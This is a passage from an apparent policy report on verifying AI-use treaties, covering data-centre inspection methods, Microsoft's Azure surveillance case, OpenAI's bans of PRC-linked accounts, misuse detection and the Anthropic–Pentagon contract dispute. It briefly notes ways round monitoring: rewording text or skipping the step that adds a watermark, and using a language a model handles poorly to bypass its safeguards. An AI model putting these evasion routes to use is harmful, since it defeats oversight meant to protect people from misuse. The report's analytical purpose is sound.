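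Inspectors would also have to recognise a banned request when they sampled one. Suppose the officer sends those 1,000 requests, the inspectors sample a million of the billion, and their software wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent requests. They would then have about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, one real violation, which the accused state could plausibly dismiss as another error. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, first asking for an explanation, then conducting a focused investigation, and eventually imposing a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. But inspectors couldn't investigate 1,000 alarms a month very thoroughly, particularly if the requests contained medical or military secrets.

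### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group their methods into six layers. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that a state using several would be less exposed if one failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the code, model and data they used | Inspectors may have to trust chips that a rival designed or made |
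| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data passing between chips or servers | A tap that sees all the traffic needs redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Devices measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals, while trusted computers rerun samples | The measurements give only a rough count of operations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get protected opportunities and incentives to report violations | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
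| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments use human sources, hacking and intercepted messages | Third countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, since they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant staff should visit an inspectors' office for the same length of time, so that an employer can't tell who reported something. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Those numbers may fall as AI does more of the engineering. Misuse may also have fewer witnesses than development, because a handful of people can misuse a model that took hundreds to build.

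The technical layers also help less when the violation is small, because the error margins of analog sensors can conceal a modest amount of inference. Baker and colleagues think that only chip features and network taps might verify rules on small-scale use of advanced models. To verify a use ban, a state may therefore have two technical layers to rely on instead of the full set of six layers, and both need a lot of development.

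Chip features would give the most precise evidence, but their security record is mixed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high-level certification. If inspectors found a serious flaw in the hardware of AI chips already in use, they might have to insist that the chips be replaced. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

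Separate devices avoid some of this, because their makers can keep them simple and both sides can take samples apart. But close monitoring could require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which means millions of devices. In mid-2025 Baker and colleagues still listed the following among the things that somebody had to develop or build:

- chip security designs that outside experts have examined thoroughly
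- taps, and software that can show from their data that a site ran only its declared work
- sensors, and reliable estimates of the power and time each type of work needs
- tests for code and data designed to fool a rerun
- server enclosures that resist tampering
- small computing clusters that both sides can secure

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the hardware. They think that confidential computing, a security feature already present in some leading AI chips, could allow a rapid start, and that engineers could perhaps design and install separate devices within months. Baker and colleagues expect existing versions of confidential computing to be hackable. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but all the parties wanted the pilot to succeed. Baker and colleagues' caution seems more appropriate for a treaty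 between rivals, where one side may have the motive and expertise to break the system. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their neutral data centre faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

### Designs and disclosures in 2026

Few people are working on these gaps so far. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended what was billed as the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a broader meeting on evidence about AI systems in May 2026, according to the research organisation FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

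In 2026 Cankaya also published a draft design for a system that engineers could add to existing data centres. Network taps would make cryptographic commitments to the traffic, and isolated computers would rerun samples of it. According to a later note, version 0.2 of the design was already outdated because zero-knowledge proofs were closer to practical use than Cankaya had thought. An operator can use such a proof to show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model or the data. This would remove much of the need for a heavily guarded facility.

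The computing time these proofs take depends heavily on how many the inspectors need. zkLLM, a proof system from 2024 that Harack and colleagues cite, takes about 800 seconds on one chip to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, proving the 60 samples that would probably expose a large training run would take one chip about 13 hours. This generously assumes that proving a slice of training takes about as long as proving a single run of the model. A million proofs would keep 9,300 chips busy for a day. A proof that the declared model answered a request also doesn't show that the request was allowed.

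Measurements like these describe single components. How often a complete system would catch a state that was trying to cheat is still unknown.

The proposal in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) would require less detail. AI companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power, for example between AI research, safety research and serving outside customers. Independent auditors, ideally with government support, would have to confirm that the computing power they can see follows the reported split and that the company is not using other computing power elsewhere. An agreement could then cap the share that goes to AI research, say at 10%.

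Auditors could use the sampling and accounting methods above and report only a few percentages, which would reveal much less than a full record of requests. But the categories depend partly on purpose. Lifland points out that a model serving outside customers might be doing AI research whose results return to the company. Auditors who saw only the data centre's activity could correctly classify that work as outside use and still get the company's research share wrong. An experiment that improved both a model's safety and its general ability would be similarly hard to classify.

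### Why use is harder to regulate than training

Harack and colleagues give four reasons why limits on deployment are generally harder to verify than limits on development. People use models in many situations, in many places and on many kinds of equipment, so a rule that suits one setting may not suit another. Checking use also exposes more private and secret information. Inspectors may see patients' records or an army's plans, rather than the valuable code they might see when reviewing a training run.

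The other two reasons place conflicting demands on inspectors. Harack and colleagues warn that even a small amount of use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, so inspectors would need to examine a large proportion of all requests. They also note that most ways of verifying an answer take many times longer than producing it. Inspectors can avoid most of that work by checking only a sample when a violation is large, as with an undeclared training run, but they have to check nearly everything when one request can do serious damage.

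The operator could instead run automated tests on every request as it arrives. Harack and colleagues consider this feasible for quick tests, though it would slow the service. It would also put the inspectors' test material on the operator's machines, where the operator might study it and learn to evade the tests.

Both approaches also require control over the models, because neither covers copies running on hardware that no inspector monitors.

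### The same request can be lawful or forbidden

Harack and colleagues give the example of searching software for security flaws, which a specialist may do lawfully when a company hires them to test its systems, and which a criminal may also do to prepare a break-in.

Suppose a bank hires a tester, who gives a model the code for the bank's login page and asks it to find weaknesses. A thief who has stolen the code sends the same request to the same model. The model performs the same operations and may return the same answer. A rerun would match the record in both cases. Only the tester has the bank's permission, which is recorded in a contract outside the data centre.

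Harack and colleagues suggest that states might allow only certain users, such as security specialists working on defence, to make sensitive requests. Inspectors would then check the user's identity instead of guessing a request's purpose from its text.

This works less well when the user is a government. A military cyber unit may have good reasons to search for flaws in software that its own country uses. If a rival country uses the same software, the unit can also use the results to attack that country. The unit would be on the list of permitted users, and its requests would be defensive work until somebody decided to exploit the results. Inspectors would need evidence of that decision, which might leave no trace at the site.

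### Which use rules inspectors could check

A working system could still verify some rules about use. Harack and colleagues list several candidates, including limits on models, topics, users and computation per user. Another is a requirement that a model operate in one language, since users can sometimes get around safeguards by writing in a language that the model handles less well. The table lists some of these alongside rules that a treaty might contain but that couldn't be verified from a data centre's records.

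| Rule | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run only approved models | The model's fingerprint against a list | Copies on undeclared machines |
| Refuse requests on banned topics | Sampled requests and answers | Rare or disguised requests |
| Let only permitted users make sensitive requests | Login records against a list | A permitted user acting for somebody else |
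| Limit each user's computation | Operations recorded for each account | One user with several accounts |
| Search for software flaws only for defence | Who asked, and about which software | What the user did with the answer |
| Do not use AI to choose people for arrest | Whether a request mentions arrest | A ranking that never mentions its purpose |
| Have a person make the final decision | Whether the model's output went to a person | Whether that person really considered it |

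The first four rules refer to things that pass through the data centre, so inspectors have a chance of checking them. The approved-model rule is probably the easiest to check, because inspectors can compare a model's fingerprint with the list without having to interpret any requests. The last three rules depend on what people intend or do outside the data centre. Inspectors enforcing a ban on ranking residents for arrest might catch an officer who typed that purpose into the request, but a careful officer would only ask the model to score the files for "priority".

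Negotiators could make the rule easier to check by banning all ranking of named individuals at declared sites. But they would have to exempt the health ministry to keep vaccination lists legal, and inspectors would then have to make sure that the police weren't using the ministry's account.

Models carried on weapons are beyond the reach of all this, since they run outside data centres.

### Who keeps the records, and for how long

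Under these designs, the accused state or a company on its territory keeps the readable records, while the rival state holds only the codes. If the operator refuses to produce a record, the inspectors can prove that it is withholding something but can't say what, so the treaty would have to treat the refusal itself as a violation.

States would have to negotiate how soon checks take place. Automated tests could stop some forbidden requests immediately, whereas a rerun at a neutral facility could take much longer. Harack and colleagues expect that states may insist on a delay before anyone checks sensitive work, and might shorten it as they come to trust the system. A delay of a few weeks might leave time to stop a long training run, but not to prevent arrests based on a ranking.

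Delay also conflicts with privacy. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could protect users by keeping data for only a short period, perhaps days, especially when the checks have found nothing wrong. If reports of mass arrests emerged six months later, the inspectors would still have the codes, but the operator would have lawfully deleted the records those codes referred to.

If a sampled record revealed a violation, the inspectors would know which model ran and at which site, so they could attribute the violation to an AI system much more firmly than in most disputes about AI use. They might still not know whether the government had ordered the work or a customer had done it without the cloud company's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies and host governments to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to detect. A government that failed to report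 one would then come under suspicion itself.

Baker and colleagues also consider letting users with small amounts of data declare that they comply, with no further checks. This would protect many people's privacy and make little difference to the search for large violations, because a cheat would need an impractical number of small users to cooperate. But 100,000 files of 2,000 tokens each come to less than a gigabyte of text, so the officer with the arrest list might qualify for the exemption, depending on where negotiators set the data limit.

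## Surveillance on commercial cloud and chatbot services

Technology companies already hold some of the records that treaty inspectors would want, because armies rent their servers and officials type requests into their chatbots. Two episodes from 2025 and 2026 show how much suppliers can learn from these records. Microsoft knew which army was its customer but did not look at the files the army had stored. In OpenAI's case, the company read what users had typed and still could not establish exactly whom they worked for.

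### An army's phone intercepts on Microsoft's servers

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate, customised area within Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. Microsoft says that Nadella attended for 10 minutes and that the meeting was about cybersecurity. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but on Azure it began storing the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Several sources said the project's goal was "a million calls an hour".

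Storing a call does not take AI. But the unit reportedly also used Azure to transcribe and translate what it had collected, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). A ban on using AI for mass surveillance would plausibly have covered that. No treaty contained such a ban. The closest rule was in Microsoft's standard terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. (EU privacy law also restricts how companies process personal data at sites in Europe.)

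The public learned of the project more than three years after it began. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had grown nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft says there's no evidence its Azure and AI models have harmed*. Microsoft then interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the defence ministry had broken its terms. It added that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

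The joint investigation, published on 6 August, drew on 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked company documents. According to the documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. But dozens of army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

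Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry.

### What the reviewers read

The second review relied on financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither Microsoft nor Covington opened any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not do so in this type of investigation. The reviewers found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's account, including information about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. CBS News noted that Microsoft did not elaborate on what the evidence showed. A storage bill can show how much data a customer keeps and in which country,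 but not whether the data consists of intercepted calls or aerial photographs.

Microsoft therefore depended on outsiders for much of what it knew. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. The two reviews had similar limits, yet the first found no breach and the second, four months later, led to a cut-off. One important difference was that, by August, reporters had named a unit, a type of data and a country. Treaty inspectors with access only to business records would probably need an equally specific tip.

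Some Microsoft employees may have known more than headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit was not supposed to tell the company's Israeli managers exactly what it was storing, but that the managers could easily work it out once they heard it was audio and the army had run out of space. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal investigation. The Israeli newspaper Globes, as cited by The Decoder, reported that Microsoft had examined whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises to look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, and describes a new channel for anonymous reports. An employee who holds a clearance may have to keep a government's secrets from their own employer.

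The Israeli military responded to the August investigation by saying that Microsoft was not working, and had not worked, with it on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in September, or with a document from the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, in a US criminal case. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, a news report from October 2026, the Shin Bet told the FBI in the document that Israeli authorities had been unable since September 2025 to access the original recordings of a suspect's calls, because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. If the report is accurate, an Israeli agency has confirmed that intercepted calls were on Microsoft's cloud, but not that they came from mass collection, since these were recordings of one man's two phone lines.

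Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, and it could disable the services without proving that mass surveillance had taken place. A government that accused another of breaking a treaty on this evidence would be in a weaker position, because the accused government could say that the files were something else.

The cut-off may also have come too late to have much effect. Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the surveillance data out of the country within days of the August report, according to the Guardian's account in GeekWire, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The Shin Bet document suggests that the unit left at least some originals behind.

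i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that two advocacy groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, filed a complaint with the Dutch data protection authority on 7 December 2026. They submitted internal documents from a Microsoft whistleblower that reportedly link data at the company's site in Middenmeer to an Israeli government smartphone app that Palestinians use. EU law lets the authority demand access to personal data that a company is processing, so it could examine stored files that Israel had not chosen to share. By contrast, the FBI has six of the suspect's recordings only because the Shin Bet provided them.

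### Requests for monitoring tools on ChatGPT

OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, publishes regular reports on accounts it has banned for misuse. Its *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes several banned accounts that the company linked to government entities in the People's Republic of China (PRC). One user asked for help with project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would supposedly scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, on behalf of a government client. Another asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, were travelling.

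OpenAI saw these requests in far more detail than Microsoft saw anything on Azure, but the requests were for paperwork, and neither user ran any monitoring through ChatGPT. OpenAI could not confirm that a Chinese government entity had ever used either tool. It banned the accounts, which ended its own involvement but would not have stopped anyone from building the tools elsewhere.

Both users also stated their purpose in the request, which a careful official would not do, so the published cases probably over-represent careless users. OpenAI calls the cases a limited snapshot, and thought the activity looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than an institution adopting it.

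The evidence of links to the Chinese state is mostly circumstantial. In the October 2025 cases, OpenAI used phrases such as "apparently linked" and published few of its reasons. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), which mostly concerns covert propaganda, gives more detail. The operators of one group of accounts wrote in Simplified Chinese, hid their location with VPNs (OpenAI does not offer its models in China) and repeatedly used terms typical of China's public security system. They asked for risk assessments on protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai. They also asked for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send warnings. The model replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but offered no ideas for collecting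 it.

OpenAI concluded that these accounts were probably supporting the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. Operators in another group had uploaded their own work reports, from which OpenAI judged that they probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Even if that is right, it is unclear whether an official ordered the work or a contractor was trying to impress one. A treaty would have to say whether a state is responsible in both cases.

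### How much a supplier can see

The difference between the two companies comes largely from what each was selling. As a customer moves from a hosted chatbot towards its own hardware, the supplier first loses the ability to monitor the customer's requests, then the amount of use, and finally the customer itself.

| Arrangement | What the supplier can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, logs kept | Requests, answers and account details | What the user did with the answers, and often the user's real employer |
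| Hosted model, no logs kept | Requests as they arrive, and total use afterwards | What anyone asked last month |
| Rented servers | The paying customer, the amount of storage and computing, and the location | The contents of files, if it keeps its promise not to look |
| On-premises use | The sale, and perhaps updates or licence checks | Almost everything the customer does |
| Downloaded weights (the file of a model's internal numbers) | At most, that somebody downloaded the file | Who runs the copies, where and for what |

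Suppliers of rented servers choose not to look at some of the customer data they could read. Microsoft could perhaps have read some of the ministry's files if it had been willing to break its promise. A treaty could require suppliers to look in defined circumstances. However, if a customer encrypts its files and keeps the only key, the supplier can't read them even if a court or an inspector orders it to.

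One government can use several of these arrangements at once. Microsoft sold the Israeli ministry AI services such as translation, rented it servers and licensed it software. An agency can also split a project among them. It might draft the proposal on a foreign chatbot such as ChatGPT and later run the finished system on its own computers, using a downloaded model. OpenAI would then have logs of the planning, but nobody outside the agency would have evidence that the plan was carried out.

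Some Chinese operators may already work in roughly this way. OpenAI reported in 2026 that China's strategy for "cyber special operations", a term for covert online campaigns, emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally. OpenAI could not tell why the groups it banned in June had used an American model instead.

### A million false alarms a day

Providers of hosted models can't have people read every conversation, so they must use software to flag suspicious ones. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day, and 1,000 of them break a ban on mass surveillance. Suppose also that the software detects 99% of the forbidden conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. These figures are invented, and the assumed accuracy is fairly optimistic.

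Suppose a supplier handles a billion conversations a day, of which 1,000 are forbidden, and its detector catches 99% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day, it would correctly flag 990 conversations and wrongly flag about a million. About one alert in a thousand would be real, the same proportion as for inspectors who sample a data centre's requests. If a person needed two minutes to check each alert, the supplier would need more than 4,000 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading harmless conversations. Catching all 1,000 forbidden conversations would add only 10 real alerts a day. To make about half the alerts real, the supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in a million.

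Monitoring could work much better if it covered accounts instead of single conversations. If 300 million accounts each hold 100 conversations a month and false alarms occur at random, an innocent account will get one every 10 months on average. Its chance of getting five or more in a month is about 7 in 100 million, so only about 20 innocent accounts would reach that mark each month, few enough for people to investigate properly.

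False alarms cluster on certain users. A journalist who covers police surveillance, for example, might set off five in an afternoon. The method also misses anyone who needs only a few requests or who spreads a large job over many accounts. It would do little to catch an intelligence officer who uploads one large file and asks for a ranking. It is better suited to catching persistent operators, such as the groups in OpenAI's June report, which made many related requests over time.

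### Tracing a text back to the model that wrote it

An investigator may instead start with a document or post and try to determine whether an AI model produced it. The three main methods are checking for a watermark, running a detector and searching stored outputs.

A common type of text watermark slightly biases a model's word choice in a way readers don't notice. Before the model picks each token, the program uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves and slightly favours one of them. Someone with the key can then check what share of the tokens came from the favoured half. It should be about 50% in ordinary writing and higher in watermarked text.

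Suppose the watermark raises this to 65%. In a text of 200 tokens, about 130 would then come from the favoured half, and the chance of an unmarked text containing that many is less than 1 in 50,000. In a comment of 30 tokens, about 20 would come from the favoured half, and an unmarked comment would reach that by luck about 1 time in 20. This is a serious weakness for investigations like OpenAI's, because both groups in the June report mostly produced short comments. Investigators could pool the posts from one account, but only if they were confident that the same source had written them.

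Rewording a text weakens this kind of watermark, and people who run a downloaded model can usually leave out the step that adds it. Editing a picture can likewise weaken a watermark hidden in its pixels, and people can make pictures with software that adds no watermark. Even an intact watermark normally identifies the model or its supplier, not the user.

Detectors need no key because they use a text's style to estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote it. Relying on style also means that their error rates can vary with the language, the subject and how heavily a person edited the text. Detectors are also poorly suited to showing which account produced a text, or on whose behalf.

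Searching stored outputs can give much stronger evidence, because an exact match can lead to an account and a time. For example, in its June 2026 investigation, OpenAI identified posts on X whose text and images its models had generated for the banned accounts. It also examined X accounts that were spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data. None of them appeared to have posted text from its models, and OpenAI connected them to the same network only through their behaviour, such as reposting one another and commenting on the same post within hours.

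Only the supplier can run such a search, and only while it still has the logs. Outsiders also have to trust that the logs are genuine. Cryptographic commitments like those proposed for data centres would help, because a supplier that had handed them over each day could not later invent an old conversation.

None of this helps much with surveillance, because the output usually stays inside the agency. An arrest list becomes available for testing only if somebody leaks it. Even then a list of names and scores would be a poor carrier for a text watermark, since the model has almost no freedom in choosing the words. (Tracing an airstrike to a recommendation from software is a different problem again, with wreckage and witnesses in place of text.)

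### If suppliers had to report to a treaty body

Each company currently decides what to disclose. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and presents them as part of a defence of "democratic AI" against authoritarian governments. Even if the findings are correct, a Chinese diplomat could fairly ask whether the company would publish an equally detailed report on an American agency. Microsoft disclosed its findings after pressure from reporters, employees and investors. Amazon did not acknowledge a request for information from EFF, a digital-rights group.

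A treaty could require every large supplier to keep logs for a set period and report the same types of activity, whichever government was involved. The treaty body could then combine the reports, which would be valuable because a single supplier often sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company increasingly disrupts groups that appear to use several AI models, and its 2026 report of the same title adds that they may use different models at different stages of their work.

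Cloud companies could report the military and police customers that rent more than a certain amount of storage or computing, without opening any files. Such reports might have alerted the treaty body to the Israeli ministry's account in the Netherlands well before August 2025. They would not have shown what the account was for, but the body could have asked, and a refusal to answer would have been informative. Company headquarters or an independent auditor would have to make the reports, since local staff may be under pressure from the government they serve.

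A government can avoid all this by moving to another provider. +972 Magazine describes a 2022 legal opinion in which Israel's Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres inside Israel under the government's Nimbus programme, to keep government and security data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. By May 2026 the defence ministry's IT units had moved much of their cloud work to those two companies, according to the Globes report cited by The Decoder. The Shin Bet's lost recordings would give other governments another reason to switch, since they suggest that a foreign supplier can cut a security service off from its own evidence.

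A reporting duty would therefore work best against governments that don't expect it or can't easily leave commercial cloud services. Its effect on other governments depends on how difficult and expensive leaving would be, and accounts from Unit 8200 conflict on this. Some sources said the army's own servers could not hold the data, while another said that buying servers and processors would have been significantly cheaper than moving the data to Microsoft.

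Storage is not a great obstacle. At 20 terabytes a drive, 11,500 terabytes would fit on 575 drives, which take up a few racks. Transcription is more demanding. If each call lasts two minutes, a million calls an hour contain about 33,000 hours of speech. If one chip can transcribe 100 hours of speech in an hour, the agency would need about 330 chips running all the time. That speed is an assumption, and newer software may be much faster. Software 10 times as fast would reduce the number of chips to 33.

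Either number is too small for satellites to find reliably, but if the chips are comparable to H100s, both exceed the limit of 16 above which MIRI's draft treaty would require registration. A state that left foreign suppliers to avoid their logs might therefore have to declare its own machines or hide them. Inspectors at a declared site could count the chips, and with enough access they might recognise that the workload was speech transcription. They would still need a file or someone who worked there to find out whose calls were being transcribed.

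## Limits written into military contracts with AI companies

A company can write limits into a contract even if it can't see what its customer does. Anthropic did this when it supplied its Claude models to the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed most other military work, including offensive cyber operations. This was a small use ban between one supplier and one customer. The two disputed the limits in early 2026, and the resulting lawsuits produced an unusually detailed record of what Anthropic could observe.

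### What each side demanded, and what OpenAI signed

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

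Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. US agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

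OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War for classified networks on 27 February, the day the deadline expired. It published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes". It may not use them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or for "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including surveillance that uses purchased data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

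OpenAI named the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions, but its contract relies much more on existing law. Anthropic's terms banned lethal autonomous warfare outright, while OpenAI's clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. Anyone checking compliance would first have to know how the department's lawyers interpret that rule. OpenAI's surveillance ban depends on intent, which is hard to establish from a log of requests. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if they later change, but the published clauses give a version date only for the directive on autonomous weapons.

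### The government's response and two court rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department formalised the designation on 3 March. The next day its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

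The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, and that the first statute covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not open insistence on contract terms. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would.

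For now, the two rulings exclude Anthropic from defence work but protect it from the wider bans. In September, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Who could have known about a breach

If an analyst on a classified network had used Claude in 2025 to combine the purchased movement records of a million Americans, Anthropic would almost certainly not have found out. The California court found that the company's limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't read the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, came with software that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software couldn't block anything.

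This lack of access helped Anthropic in court. Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that argument and said its real worry was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the lack of access also meant that Anthropic could not check whether the department was keeping to the contract.

The department and perhaps its contractors would have held any evidence. A colleague of the analyst could have complained internally, but might have committed a crime by telling Anthropic or a reporter. Even the contracts were hard to obtain. The Intercept, a news site, had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

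Reports that the military had used Claude in operations rested on weak evidence. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that US forces used it in the operation that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, through Anthropic's partnership with the defence contractor Palantir. The military later confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Neither report establishes a breach, because Anthropic's terms allowed intelligence analysis and operational planning. To establish one, an outsider would have to know what Claude contributed and whether a person chose the targets.

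Anthropic may have been trying to find out more itself. Michael told the California court that an Anthropic executive, while talking to one of the military's software vendors, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The court could not tell from the record what the executive was worried about. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has disputed that its outreach was meant to signal disapproval of any specific operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection, but the department still cited the question as a reason for distrust. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask how the military uses their products.

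### What the proposed safeguards would reveal

OpenAI argued that its red lines were easier to enforce than Anthropic's because it would not rely on the contract alone. It would keep its models in the cloud, run its own filters on their use and have staff with security clearances "in the loop". OpenAI said this set-up would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the lines. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". Anthropic later apologised for the memo.

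| Safeguard | What it could reveal | To whom | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only access | That the supplied model runs on servers and not aboard a drone, and how much the customer uses it | The company and whoever hosts the servers | What happens to the answers |
| Filters run by the company | Requests that look like surveillance or targeting | The company, if alerts reach its staff | Requests that look innocent out of context |
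| Company staff with clearances | The purpose of projects they work on | Those staff, and colleagues cleared for the same work | Projects they know nothing about |
| Audit rights | Past requests and answers, if somebody kept logs | The auditors | Deleted records and work done on other models |

OpenAI says that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device. That is probably right for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but it is less clear for a missile battery that receives a list of targets from a server before launch.

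Filters would give the company the broadest view of how its models are used, but many requests would be as ambiguous as those that inspectors would sample at a data centre. An analyst might upload location records for 5,000 phones and ask which owners had met. This could be legitimate if the phones belonged to foreign agents, but it could breach the contract if the analyst was deliberately tracking Americans. The file might contain only device numbers, which would not be enough to distinguish the two cases. OpenAI has also not explained whether staff outside the classified network could read an alert about such a request.

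Employees with clearances could ask the analyst whose phones these were. If the answer troubled them, they couldn't tell the public, or perhaps even most of OpenAI's management. Audits would be most like treaty inspection, because auditors could compare stored requests with the legal authorisation for each project. But the clauses OpenAI published include no right to audit. The remedy OpenAI names for a breach is to terminate the contract, which would also end whatever ability it had to see the department's use.

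The customer may also want weaker filters. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", according to documents that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says the phrase was not in the version it signed (Direct Message News, 2026, *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract*).

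None of these safeguards would give foreign governments evidence directly. They would have to trust OpenAI's account of its own customer, and OpenAI could publish one only if the US government allowed it.

### Who decides what is lawful

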